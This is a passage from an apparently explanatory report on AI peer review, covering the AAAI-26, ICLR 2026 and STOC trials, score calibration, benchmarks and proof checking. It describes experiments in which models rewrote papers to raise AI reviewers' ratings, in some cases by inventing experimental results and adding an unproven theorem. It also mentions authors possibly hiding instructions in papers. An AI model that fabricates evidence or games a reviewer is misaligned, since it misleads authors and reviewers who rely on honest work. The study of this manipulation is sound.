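The instructions limited the model's search for earlier work to papers published at leading venues and excluded preprints, the papers that researchers post online before peer review. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, almost a year before reviewing began. An idea that had been circulating as a preprint for six months could therefore have passed as new. There may be good reasons not to hold unreviewed work against an author, but a researcher who wants to know whether anyone has already had an idea needs a wider search.

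The whole process cost less than $1 per paper, or under $23,000 for the conference, and OpenAI donated the credits. The team has kept the exact prompts secret because it feared that authors would tailor their papers to the prompts or hide instructions in the papers.

### Ratings from authors and committee members

The team attached a questionnaire to every review, human or AI, and invited authors and committee members to fill it in. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Participation was voluntary, anonymous and unpaid, and did not affect decisions, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of Human- and AI-Generated Peer Reviews at AAAI 2026* (2025).

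The survey drew 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Biswas and colleagues give no response rate, but it must have been low. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) puts the number of authors at 75,000. Even if every committee member was also an author and nobody responded twice, fewer than 8% of the people involved took part. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so at least 97% of those reviews have no author rating.

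The comparison uses nine statements that appeared in both kinds of questionnaire. AI reviews had the better average on six and human reviews on three, and all nine differences were statistically significant. The paper highlights the five largest of the six leads for AI reviews.

| What the respondents rated | Better average | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors accurately | AI | 0.67 |
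| Raising points the respondent had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Useful suggestions on presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Useful suggestions on research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors in the review | Human | 0.22 |
| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

One step on the scale, such as from "neutral" to "agree", is one point, so even the largest lead is about two thirds of a step. The first and seventh rows conflict less than they seem to, because a reviewer who makes many technical criticisms will usually find more real errors and also make more mistaken criticisms than one who makes few.

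The sizes of these differences are hard to interpret because the mix of respondents was different for the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the questionnaires on human reviews but 29% of those on AI reviews. If authors gave every review 0 for thoroughness and committee members gave every review 1, AI reviews would average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, even though nobody thought the AI reviews were better. Biswas and colleagues also calculated the differences separately for each group, and these figures are a better guide than the pooled ones. They show a stronger preference for AI reviews among authors than among committee members, so the mix of respondents cannot explain all of the results.

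Authors may also have felt more warmly about the AI reviews because those offered advice without a score, while human reviewers gave scores that could lead to rejection. The paper acknowledges that people chose whether to respond and that this could bias the results. It also reports that authors whose papers were accepted and those whose papers were rejected both rated the AI reviews as more thorough, which makes it less likely that resentment over rejection produced the result. But only the human reviews included scores, whether or not a paper was accepted, so this comparison doesn't rule out the effect of being scored. Everyone also knew which review came from the AI, and 57.8% of respondents said they had expected AI reviews to be useful. The researchers who ran the survey had also built the AI review system.

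When asked about the AI reviews alone, 53.9% of respondents found them useful and 20.2% did not, while 61.5% expected such reviews to be useful in future. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that it had raised important points that the human reviews left out, and 37.6% disagreed.

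### Complaints about context and minor faults

The survey also collected 320 usable written comments, which the team sorted into themes with the help of GPT-5.4. Respondents most often praised the reviews for turning criticisms into revisions an author could carry out. Their most frequent complaint was that the reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. The next most common complaints were, in order, nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and misreadings, and a shallow grasp of the field. One author, who was otherwise impressed, wrote that the review leaned toward "exhaustive checklists" and did not weigh which issues most affected the paper's contribution. Another thought the system lacked the insight of someone with years in a subfield, for example in recognising the novelty of work slightly outside the mainstream.

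Biswas and colleagues treat these faults as separate problems. They regard length as easy to fix with tighter limits on output, and describe the ranking of issues by importance as an area of ongoing research. But fixing length depends partly on ranking, because a shorter review is only better if it keeps the important points, and a model that cannot tell a fatal flaw from a trivial one will drop some of each.

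The extra length is a greater burden when authors must reply to every point. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, points out that AAAI-26 did not require a point-by-point reply to the AI review, whereas life science journals usually require one for every reviewer. Li has seen an AI review make more than 30 points about a single paper, and expects authors to think much less of such reviews when they must answer every point. That seems likely, because an irrelevant comment takes seconds to skip but can take an afternoon to answer, or require a new experiment if the editor insists.

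Li also accepts that authors who judge reviews may simply prefer whichever one asks for less work. At AAAI-26 this bias should have favoured the shorter human reviews, at least among authors who meant to act on the comments, but authors preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. Either they valued the detail or they did not count it as work because they had no duty to reply.

Studies at journals disagree about whether AI or human reviews are better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) summarises two of them. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from an AI rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. In King and Worthington's own experiments, AI reviews did better on every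 measure they tried, even against well-paid human experts. Li objects that they used ChatGPT to judge some of the reviews, since one model may favour another's style of reasoning, and that the editors they consulted had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. The AAAI-26 survey is stronger on that last point because its respondents knew the papers well, but weaker than the cardiology study because they knew which reviews came from an AI.

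### Planted weaknesses in published papers

Opinions about a review can't show how many of a paper's faults the review missed, so Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark of papers with deliberately added faults, called SPECS after the five stages. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference whose source files were public. They used GPT-5.4 to introduce one weakness at a time into these files, for example by removing a needed baseline or misinterpreting the data. They kept an edit only if it matched the right place in the source and the paper still compiled, which left 783 altered versions.

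The full system reviewed each version, as did a simple baseline, a model given a single prompt to review the paper. Another language model then decided whether each review had caught the planted weakness. A review counted only if it explicitly identified the weakness and the judging model quoted the passage that did so. Two people checked 40 of these decisions and agreed that 39 were correct.

| Type of weakness | Altered papers | Caught by single prompt | Caught by full system |
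|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The full system did better than the single prompt on every type of fault. The single prompt was already strongest on correctness, the category closest to checking proofs and calculations, and the full system improved on it there by only 15 points, compared with 32 for story. Breaking the task into stages seems to help most with faults that a model does not look for unless told to.

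Significance has the lowest rate in both columns, which agrees with the complaints about big-picture judgement. The rate is low partly because the system left out or blurred some of the problems it had found when it combined the findings of five stages into one review. The significance stage alone caught 82 of the 154 planted weaknesses, but the final reviews mentioned only 69.

Many of the planted weaknesses were not very serious. Two reviewers independently examined 35 of them and agreed that 22 were errors a peer review should mention and nine were too minor. They split on the other four. In the presentation and significance groups, they agreed that only three of the seven weaknesses in each were worth mentioning. The benchmark therefore marks systems down for missing trivial weaknesses and partly rewards the nitpicking that survey respondents disliked.

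The original papers were also public. GPT-5 may have seen some of them in training, and its web search could in principle have found them. Either would make a planted edit easier to notice than a flaw in a new paper. Real flaws also tend to be less local. An author who chose the wrong experiment will have written the whole paper around it, whereas the pages around a planted edit still assume the original text.

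The largest gap is that Biswas and colleagues report how many planted weaknesses the reviews caught, but not how many of the other weaknesses in those reviews were real. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch every planted weakness, so, as with the critic of claimed breakthroughs, the value of a warning depends on how often the system also objects to sound work. If 20 of 100 papers contain a serious error and the system catches 64% of those 20, about 35% of its warnings are right if it also flags 30% of the other papers, and 76% if it flags 5% of them.

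The paper partly addresses this with a self-critique stage, meant to remove unsupported claims, and a survey that asked whether reviews contained technical errors or wrong suggestions. AI reviews did slightly worse than human ones on both questions, but average agreement ratings don't show how often reviews contained these problems. A more direct test would be to run the system on the 120 unaltered papers and have experts in each field mark every criticism as right, wrong or trivial.

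### Whether the reviews could rank papers

A review may not help in deciding which papers are best, even if all its criticisms are correct. Most papers have faults, and an accurate list of 15 faults can look much the same for an important paper as for a pointless one. Ranking papers requires judging how much their faults matter and how much the papers would be worth without them, and respondents found the AI reviews weakest at this.

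The pilot could not test this directly, because the AI reviews included neither the scores needed to calculate an AUC nor the probabilities needed for a Brier score. AI reviewers did give numerical scores at another conference, ICLR 2026. A researcher could still test the AAAI-26 reviews indirectly by showing each one to several experienced committee members, without the paper or the human reviews, and asking them to estimate the paper's chance of acceptance. If their estimates were no more accurate than the base rate, the reviews would contain little information about which papers the committee preferred. Biswas and colleagues report no such test and do not claim that the system can rank papers. They conclude that AI and human reviewers have complementary strengths and that the next problem is how to combine them.

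### Follow-up studies

The same university is studying AI reviews at EMNLP 2026, a natural language processing conference held in October. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (University of Texas at Austin, 2026) aims to compare the usefulness and factual accuracy of reviews written by AI tools. No results had appeared by early December 2026. According to EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers*, authors had to opt in and the AI reviews played no part in decisions, so a bad AI review could not harm a paper. But authors who volunteer for AI reviews probably like them more than most, so a favourable result would be weaker evidence about authors in general. Asking about factual accuracy could supply part of the missing false-alarm rate if authors mark individual criticisms as wrong and someone else checks them.

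Joydeep Biswas is also leading a randomised experiment at NeurIPS 2026. NeurIPS assigns consenting reviewers to one of three conditions for each paper: no AI help, open-ended use of a language model, or use with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. This addresses two weaknesses of the AAAI-26 survey, because AI help is assigned at random and the area chairs cannot favour or penalise a review because of its label. However, the experiment measures how well people review with a model's help, and a reviewer who ignores the model's bad advice will make the model look better than it is.

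AAAI has continued its pilot for the 2027 conference, using a system it revised in response to the feedback. The AI reviews still include no ratings or recommendations.

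## How AI reviewers scored papers at ICLR 2026

Thousands of AI-written reviews at another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), included scores. ICLR allowed reviewers to write with language models for its 2026 meeting, and some evidently submitted text that a model had written. The conference publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) compared fully AI-generated reviews with the rest, using all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers. Software from the detection company Pangram classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. The comparison group included both purely human reviews and those that a person wrote and a model polished.

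To check the labels, Baumann and colleagues searched 159,775 author comments and found 58 cases in which an author accused a particular reviewer of using AI. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. The detector therefore seems to miss few blatant cases, although some authors may have run a detector themselves before complaining. This check provides little evidence about how often Pangram mistakes human reviews for AI-generated ones, but the team cites earlier work that found almost no such errors on ICLR 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT.

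Even when a review is correctly labeled as AI-written, the reviewer may have chosen the rating and had a model write the reasons. The team therefore also ran a simulation in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers and rated them from 1 to 10.

### How much the reviews resembled one another

A second review is most useful when it raises points that the first one missed. To measure overlap, the team used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar content and wording get vectors that point in similar directions. The team measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They averaged this cosine over pairs of reviews of the same paper, and separately over pairs of reviews of different papers.

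| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews of different papers | 0.467 (includes AI-assisted) | 0.486 |
| Simulated reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |
| Simulated reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| The same, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |

Baumann and colleagues call the greater similarity among AI reviews a "hivemind effect", but it is small in the real reviews. If the similarities follow bell curves, a random pair of AI reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. AI reviews were also longer, and when the team compared only reviews of similar length, the figure fell to about 54%. In the simulation, two AI reviews of a paper were more alike than two human ones about 85% of the time.

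Much of the difference between those results may come from the prompt. The simulated reviewers all had the same instructions, and Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. In the real AI-written reviews, the most common phrase appeared in fewer than 1%, presumably because reviewers used different models and prompts. If a conference ran one official system on every paper, its reviews would be more like the simulated ones.

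Similar wording also doesn't prove that two reviews identify the same faults. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared the content of AI and human reviews at ICLR 2026 and Nature Communications. It classed 514 concerns in the human reviews as essential. Reviews by a GPT model covered 46% of these, while those by Llama and Qwen models covered 22% and 26%. An LLM judge still gave the GPT and Qwen reviews much higher marks for quality than the human ones. Human reviewers also miss many of each other's concerns, so 46% may not be a poor result, but the judge's marks clearly don't show how many of the essential concerns a review covers.

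### Agreement with human scores and decisions

In the simulation, GPT-5.1 gave an average rating of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. AI and human ratings correlated weakly, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But a single AI rating predicted a human reviewer's rating about as well as another human's rating did, since two human reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.14 in this sample and 0.18 across the whole conference.

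The two models' scores correlated at 0.49, much higher than the 0.14 between human reviewers. If people and models were judging the same quality and differed only through random noise, the correlation between a model's scores and people's scores should be about the square root of the product of those two numbers, √(0.49 × 0.14) ≈ 0.26. GPT-5.1's correlation with people was 0.26 and Claude's was 0.12. So at least some of what the models agreed on may be something that people do not reward, though 60 papers are too few to be sure.

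The two-committee experiments at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021 measured the noise in human decisions. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) summarises the 2021 result, in which one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted and accepted roughly 15% of those that the other rejected. These figures fit the 23% overall disagreement that Beygelzimer and colleagues reported. If each committee accepts 23 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 23, each accepts 11 or 12 that the other rejects, which is about half of its own choices and 15% of the other's 77 rejections. If both had chosen at random, each would have rejected 77% of the other's choices. The 2014 experiment suggested that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones, so we should not expect a model to match human choices closely among the best papers.

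Acceptance decisions are still a more useful standard than single ratings. On 8,015 ICLR papers with at least one human and one AI review, the average human rating predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.82, and the average AI rating with 0.71. Baumann and colleagues conclude that human ratings are more informative, but most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more ratings removes more noise. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two human and two AI reviews, the AUCs were 0.80 for human ratings and 0.75 for AI ratings, a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.11. The area chairs also read the reviews before deciding, and if they discounted those that looked AI-written, that alone would make AI ratings look less predictive.

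### Three faults behind an inflated average

An AI reviewer that gives an average score of 7.3 where people give 4.3 could be giving every paper about three points too many, or it could be giving nearly every paper a 7. In either case, it might also rank the papers in the wrong order. Suppose that five papers deserve 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8.

| Judge | A | B | C | D | E | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
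| Correct scores | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | |
| Mean too high | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | Subtract 2 |
| Spread too small | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5 | 5.2 | 5.6 | Multiply the distance from 5 by five |
| Spread too small, whole numbers only | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | B, C and D stay tied |
| Wrong order | 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 6 | None |

The usual rescaling fixes the mean and the spread together:

new score = correct mean + (old score − judge's mean) × (correct spread / judge's spread)

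Rescaling fully corrects the scores in the second and third rows. It cannot separate papers that have the same score, so it may not be able to undo a small spread once scores are rounded. The judge in the last row has exactly the right mean and spread, so a chart of its scores would look normal. But those scores have zero correlation with the correct ones, so the best rescaling gives every paper a 5.

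Stretching a narrow range of scores also magnifies its noise. If the judge in the third row varied by 0.2 points from one run to the next, the stretched scores would vary by a full point. Hatzel and colleagues had models rate each of 984 submissions to ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference, three times with the same prompt. For 36.9% of the papers, the three ratings were not all the same.

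Older models usually had the first two faults together. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large on papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected, rated borderline, or clearly accepted. The human reviewers' average scores for these groups were 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. When the models read only the text, their average scores for all three groups were between 7.0 and 7.2.

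Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, found a similar pattern in nine open-weight models, whose average ratings ranged from about 7.5 to 9.0. Their ratings were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had rated 3 or lower, but by only 0.6 to 1.0 on papers rated 7 or higher. Giving every paper an 8 would also produce small errors on highly rated papers, so those small errors are not evidence of skill. When five of the models rated 26,391 papers from the title, keywords and abstract alone, no model's ratings had a correlation above about 0.15 with human ratings, so the models also ranked papers poorly. Their stated confidence was 8 to 9 out of 10 whether their ratings were close or far off.

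In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o review papers from ICLR 2025. It rated almost all of them between 6 and 7, regardless of quality. Reviews that people wrote with a model's help were much closer to ordinary human reviews. They scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than ordinary reviews did and the strongest papers about the same.

The same study gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to make the final decisions. GPT-4o accepted 44 papers, all of which were among the 107 that the real committee had accepted. So the model was too strict when it decided from other people's reviews, although it had been too lenient when it rated papers itself. A fixed tendency to please people would not explain both results.

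More recent models differ in the ratings they give. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) examined 300 ICLR 2026 papers on matched topics. A third were rejected, a third were posters and a third were orals, the talks that ICLR reserves for its strongest papers. Three models reviewed each paper without web access and rated it 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The table shows the median ratings.

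| Decision | Human average | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Gemini's medians are exactly 2 points above those of the other two models, a difference that subtracting 2 from its ratings would correct. None of the models gave a 0 or a 10. All three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished orals from posters. Human ratings did, but each paper's human score is an average of several reviews, while each model gave a single rating on a scale with steps of 2. The orals were also chosen partly based on those human ratings.

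The average gap between a model's scores and human scores can therefore be a misleading measure of how well the model ranks papers. In the ACL study, the ratings of GPT-5.4 with its best prompt were off by 0.71 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. A judge who always answered 2.5 would have been off by only 0.64, but could not have ranked the papers at all. GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the closest human rating of each paper, compared with 0.31 between human reviewers, although choosing the closest human rating inflates the model's correlation.

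### Stricter prompts and newer models

A stricter prompt usually brings AI reviewers' average score closer to the human average while barely improving how they rank papers. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) had five models review 120 ICLR papers with a standard and a strict prompt. Under the strict prompt, a Gemini 3.5 model's average fell from 7.7 to 6.5, against a human average of 4.8, but its rank correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.45 to 0.46. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that cast the model as a conservative area chair or told it that conference ratings typically average 5.0 to 5.5. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), area-chair guidance cut the average gap from human ratings from 1.46 to 0.20 points, but the rank correlation rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

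Better instructions can widen the spread of some models' ratings. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) found that a small Qwen model's ratings were tightly clustered without guidelines and less so with the official NeurIPS guidelines.

Guo tested twenty models released between February and November 2026 on papers submitted to ICLR 2027, before the conference made any decisions. The new review form has four ratings, from clear rejection (1) to clear acceptance (4). The models showed a very strong central tendency on 24 papers, giving a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 papers, so no rescaling of either model's ratings could have ranked those 23 papers.

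The models could distinguish accepted from rejected papers better than their ratings suggested. After each review, Guo asked the model for the paper's percentile among all submissions. On a small set of ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, GPT-6 Astra's ratings had an AUC of 0.51, close to chance, while its percentiles had an AUC of 0.72. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 0.84 and 0.92. Asking for a percentile, or at least a rating on a finer scale, is therefore a better way to find the best of several ideas.

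Many newer models are too strict. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 put 62% on the accept side of the scale, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, put 10% there. Human reviewers gave an accept-side score (3 or 4) in about 24% of all first-round reviews at the conference. The two models were still far apart after being told that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers. On the smaller sample, Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

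To find the cause, Guo removed the ratings from the reviews by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 and had each model rate both sets of critiques. Replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowered the share of papers rated on the accept side by 35 percentage points. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12, and a third model judged that the papers supported most of the weaknesses in both sets. A model that finds more real faults will give lower ratings unless it also learns how many faults an acceptable paper usually has.

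The two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 between their percentiles on 57 papers. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's percentiles had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human ratings, while a third human reviewer's ratings had a correlation of 0.23. The uncertainty is large enough that the true difference could be zero. Guo has registered tests against the real decisions, which ICLR will announce on 16 December 2026. Tests on older papers are less trustworthy because models may have memorized them. Given only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27, all correctly.

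Current models differ in how they rank papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers, and their average scores ranged from 3.95 to 8.43. Rescaling could remove that difference, but the rank correlations between the models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so some pairs barely agreed on which papers were better. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, also found large differences between models on 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They used a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the ICLR papers, agreement among human reviewers was 0.34, while agreement with the human ratings was 0.36 for GPT-5 and 0.14 for DeepSeek-V3.

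### Rewriting papers to please an AI reviewer

AI reviewers' scores can be easy to manipulate even when their mean, spread and order are right. Baumann and colleagues tested this with the 60 papers from their simulation. After an AI reviewer rated each paper, they gave a second model the paper's source file and the review, and told it to rewrite the paper to address every criticism and aim for a 10. The reviewer then rated the new version. The rewriting model could not run experiments, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

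The team tested 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The average rating rose by 0.45 points after rewriting. Random variation between runs cannot explain the gain, because it would lower about as many ratings as it raised. Ratings from the GPT reviewers tended to rise more than Claude's, perhaps because GPT models had done the rewriting.

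The average rewrite added 52 hedging words such as "may" and removed 29. It also added 34 words of emphasis such as "robust" and removed 23. The rewrites also changed the content of some papers. The team read five papers whose ratings had risen by at least a point. One now had a section of made-up experimental results, including accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem without a proof. The prompts had asked for missing comparisons and deeper analysis, which the model could supply only by reinterpreting old results or inventing new ones.

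So the gain came from some mixture of polish and false evidence, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Either is a problem for an author who wants an honest verdict, because the rating can go up while the research stays the same. The experiment also doesn't show whether the rewrites would raise human reviewers' ratings, because no human reviewers were asked to rate both versions. An invented table of results can fool a person too.

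Hatzel and colleagues ran a similar test on the ACL papers with Qwen-3.6-35B, an open-weight model, over ten rounds of review and editing. For comparison, they also had the model rate unedited papers again, which Baumann and colleagues did not do.

| Instruction to the rewriting model | Rating fell | Unchanged | Rating rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28.2% | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Adapted from Baumann and colleagues' prompt | 25.3% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
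| Any edit allowed, including fabrication | 28.5% | 35.9% | 35.6% |
| Surface edits only | 22.4% | 41.7% | 36.0% |

Surface edits raised the ratings of 36% of the papers, but 27% rose with no edits. Only the surface edits had a clearly significant effect overall, and it was modest. The adapted prompt, which left out the requests that could lead to new content, had little effect. Its weak effect would make sense if added content had produced much of the gain in the ICLR experiment, but in that case allowing fabrication should have worked best here, and it did not. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training discouraged outright invention, or that new material introduced inconsistencies that the reviewer detected. Differences between the reviewing models could also explain why the studies' results differ.

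A gain of 0.45 points matters more if the reviewer's scores span a narrow range. The judge in the earlier table rated the worst paper 4.4 and the best 5.6, so the gain would move a paper more than a third of the way from that judge's lowest score to its highest. After rescaling, the gain would be 2.25 points.

### Two position papers at ICML 2026

Baumann and colleagues published their study as a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews, because any system that does must preserve the variety of reviewers' opinions and resist manipulation, and current models do neither.

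The main reply to the objection that people are also unreliable is that human reviewers make different errors from one another, while models make the same ones. Averaging four reviewers' ratings leaves a quarter of the error variance of a single rating if their errors are unrelated, but 62.5% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Similarly, a trick that fools one human reviewer may not fool another, but one rewrite can raise the ratings from several models.

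This is a strong argument against replacing a whole panel with copies of one model. The condition about variety is harder to apply, because disagreement is only useful when reviewers notice different things. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that much human disagreement is noise, and measuring textual similarity doesn't separate that noise from useful disagreement. Baumann and colleagues also want conferences to publish their prompts and model versions. AAAI kept its prompts secret to make manipulation harder, so a conference may have to choose between outside scrutiny and some protection against manipulation.

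Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Peer Review Should Be Calibrated via LLM Scoring*, argued at the same conference for using model scores to check human ones, because two reviewers can write similar comments and give very different scores. In their proposal, people still write the reviews and make the decisions. A language model generates an "anchor score" from the strengths and weaknesses each reviewer lists. If the reviewer's own rating is far from the anchor, the system prompts the reviewer to justify the rating better or revise it.

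Human reviewers seem to use the scale differently. Hatzel and colleagues note that human ratings at NeurIPS 2014 had a correlation of 0.55 after adjusting statistically for each reviewer's habits, well above the unadjusted figures from ICLR and ACL, although differences between the conferences may explain some of the gap. Chen and colleagues applied their method to reviews from ICLR 2023 to 2025, but they only simulated the effect of asking for revisions, so we don't know how real reviewers would respond.

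If the anchors are all too high by the same amount, the conference can subtract the average difference. Anchors compressed into a narrow range would do more damage. If the model gives almost every critique a 5, a reviewer who honestly gives an excellent paper a 9 will look inconsistent, and the requests for justification will push everyone towards the middle. The anchors also depend on the model version. Guo compared two models on the same critiques of 22 papers. When neither model saw the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 put 17 percentage points more of the critiques on the accept side than Opus 4.6 did. When both saw it, Opus 5.5 put 14 points fewer there. A conference that changed models between years would have to check its anchors against human ratings again before using them to question anyone's judgement.

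## Checking proofs and calculations for errors

Verdicts on proofs and calculations are easier to check than ratings of papers, because a step in a proof either follows from the ones before it or doesn't, while the choice between a 6 and an 8 is partly a matter of taste.

### The STOC 2026 trial

In November 2025, authors preparing papers for STOC 2026, a leading conference on the theory of computing, could have a Gemini-based system check their work before the deadline. STOC papers contain dense proofs that can take days to verify line by line, and referees rarely check them in full. Woodruff promised in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the check was optional and that the programme committee would not see the results, so authors risked little by submitting a shaky proof. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer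 scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the time the trial ended.

The system, which Google later named the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), ran on an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It followed several lines of reasoning about a paper in parallel and combined them. It gave authors a summary of their paper, a list of typos, and a list of possible mistakes, often tied to particular lemmas.

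Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) built a more general version for ICML, which they describe in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. They did not simply run a model many times, because checking a hard proof can take more written reasoning than the model can handle in a single run. Extra runs also raise more false alarms as they find more errors. If each run lists ten issues and has a 10% chance of including a critical error, an author who orders ten runs must read 100 issues to find one critical error on average. If the runs are independent, there is a 35% chance that none of them finds one.

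PAT instead divides the work among agents. One agent splits the paper into groups of pages that share a theme and gives more computing time to the difficult ones. Other agents each check one group, with the whole paper available for context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist.

After the trials, 124 STOC authors and 733 ICML authors answered a survey.

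| Authors' answers | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Improved clarity or readability | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a theory error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

NeurIPS (2026), which later offered PAT to its own authors, describes the 35.4% as a share of the ICML respondents whose papers had theoretical results. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the rate was higher at ICML because it is not a theory conference and its papers may be less rigorous.

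About 14 STOC authors reported a serious error. One called the error "embarrassingly simple", although the authors had missed it for months and had to change seven or eight pages to fix it. Vijay Vazirani of the University of California, Irvine, learned of a fatal bug in his algorithm in time to repair it. In another paper, the proof of a lemma was invalid but the lemma was true. All these authors could fix their work, so even a correct objection to a proof does not show that the theorem is false.

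Of the STOC authors, 93% found the feedback helpful, though only 56% found it mostly grounded. These figures are compatible because an expert can dismiss a bad objection to their own lemma in minutes, while a real bug found before the deadline may save a paper. An amateur who cannot tell bad objections from real bugs would get much less from the same report. Jayaram and colleagues say they have dealt with two common complaints, about outdated knowledge and misread PDFs, but are still working on a third, that PAT sometimes calls a correct argument wrong.

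The survey cannot show how many errors PAT missed, because the authors didn't know about those errors. We also don't know what the authors who didn't reply thought. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions to the two conferences, so the 857 responses cover at most 18% of them, and authors had more reason to reply if PAT had found a serious error in their proofs. If, for example, 500 STOC papers were checked and no author who didn't reply found a serious error, the rate would be about 3% instead of 12%.

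There was also no comparison group. An author might have found the same bug by rereading the proof for an afternoon or by asking an ordinary chatbot. A conference could test this by giving half the volunteers their reports before the deadline and the other half afterwards, then having experts look for errors in both groups' submissions.

### Precision and recall on published errors

Testing a checker on papers with known errors shows how many it misses. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers in ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors that their authors acknowledged and that led to a correction or retraction. Each model had to list every error it could find and give its location.

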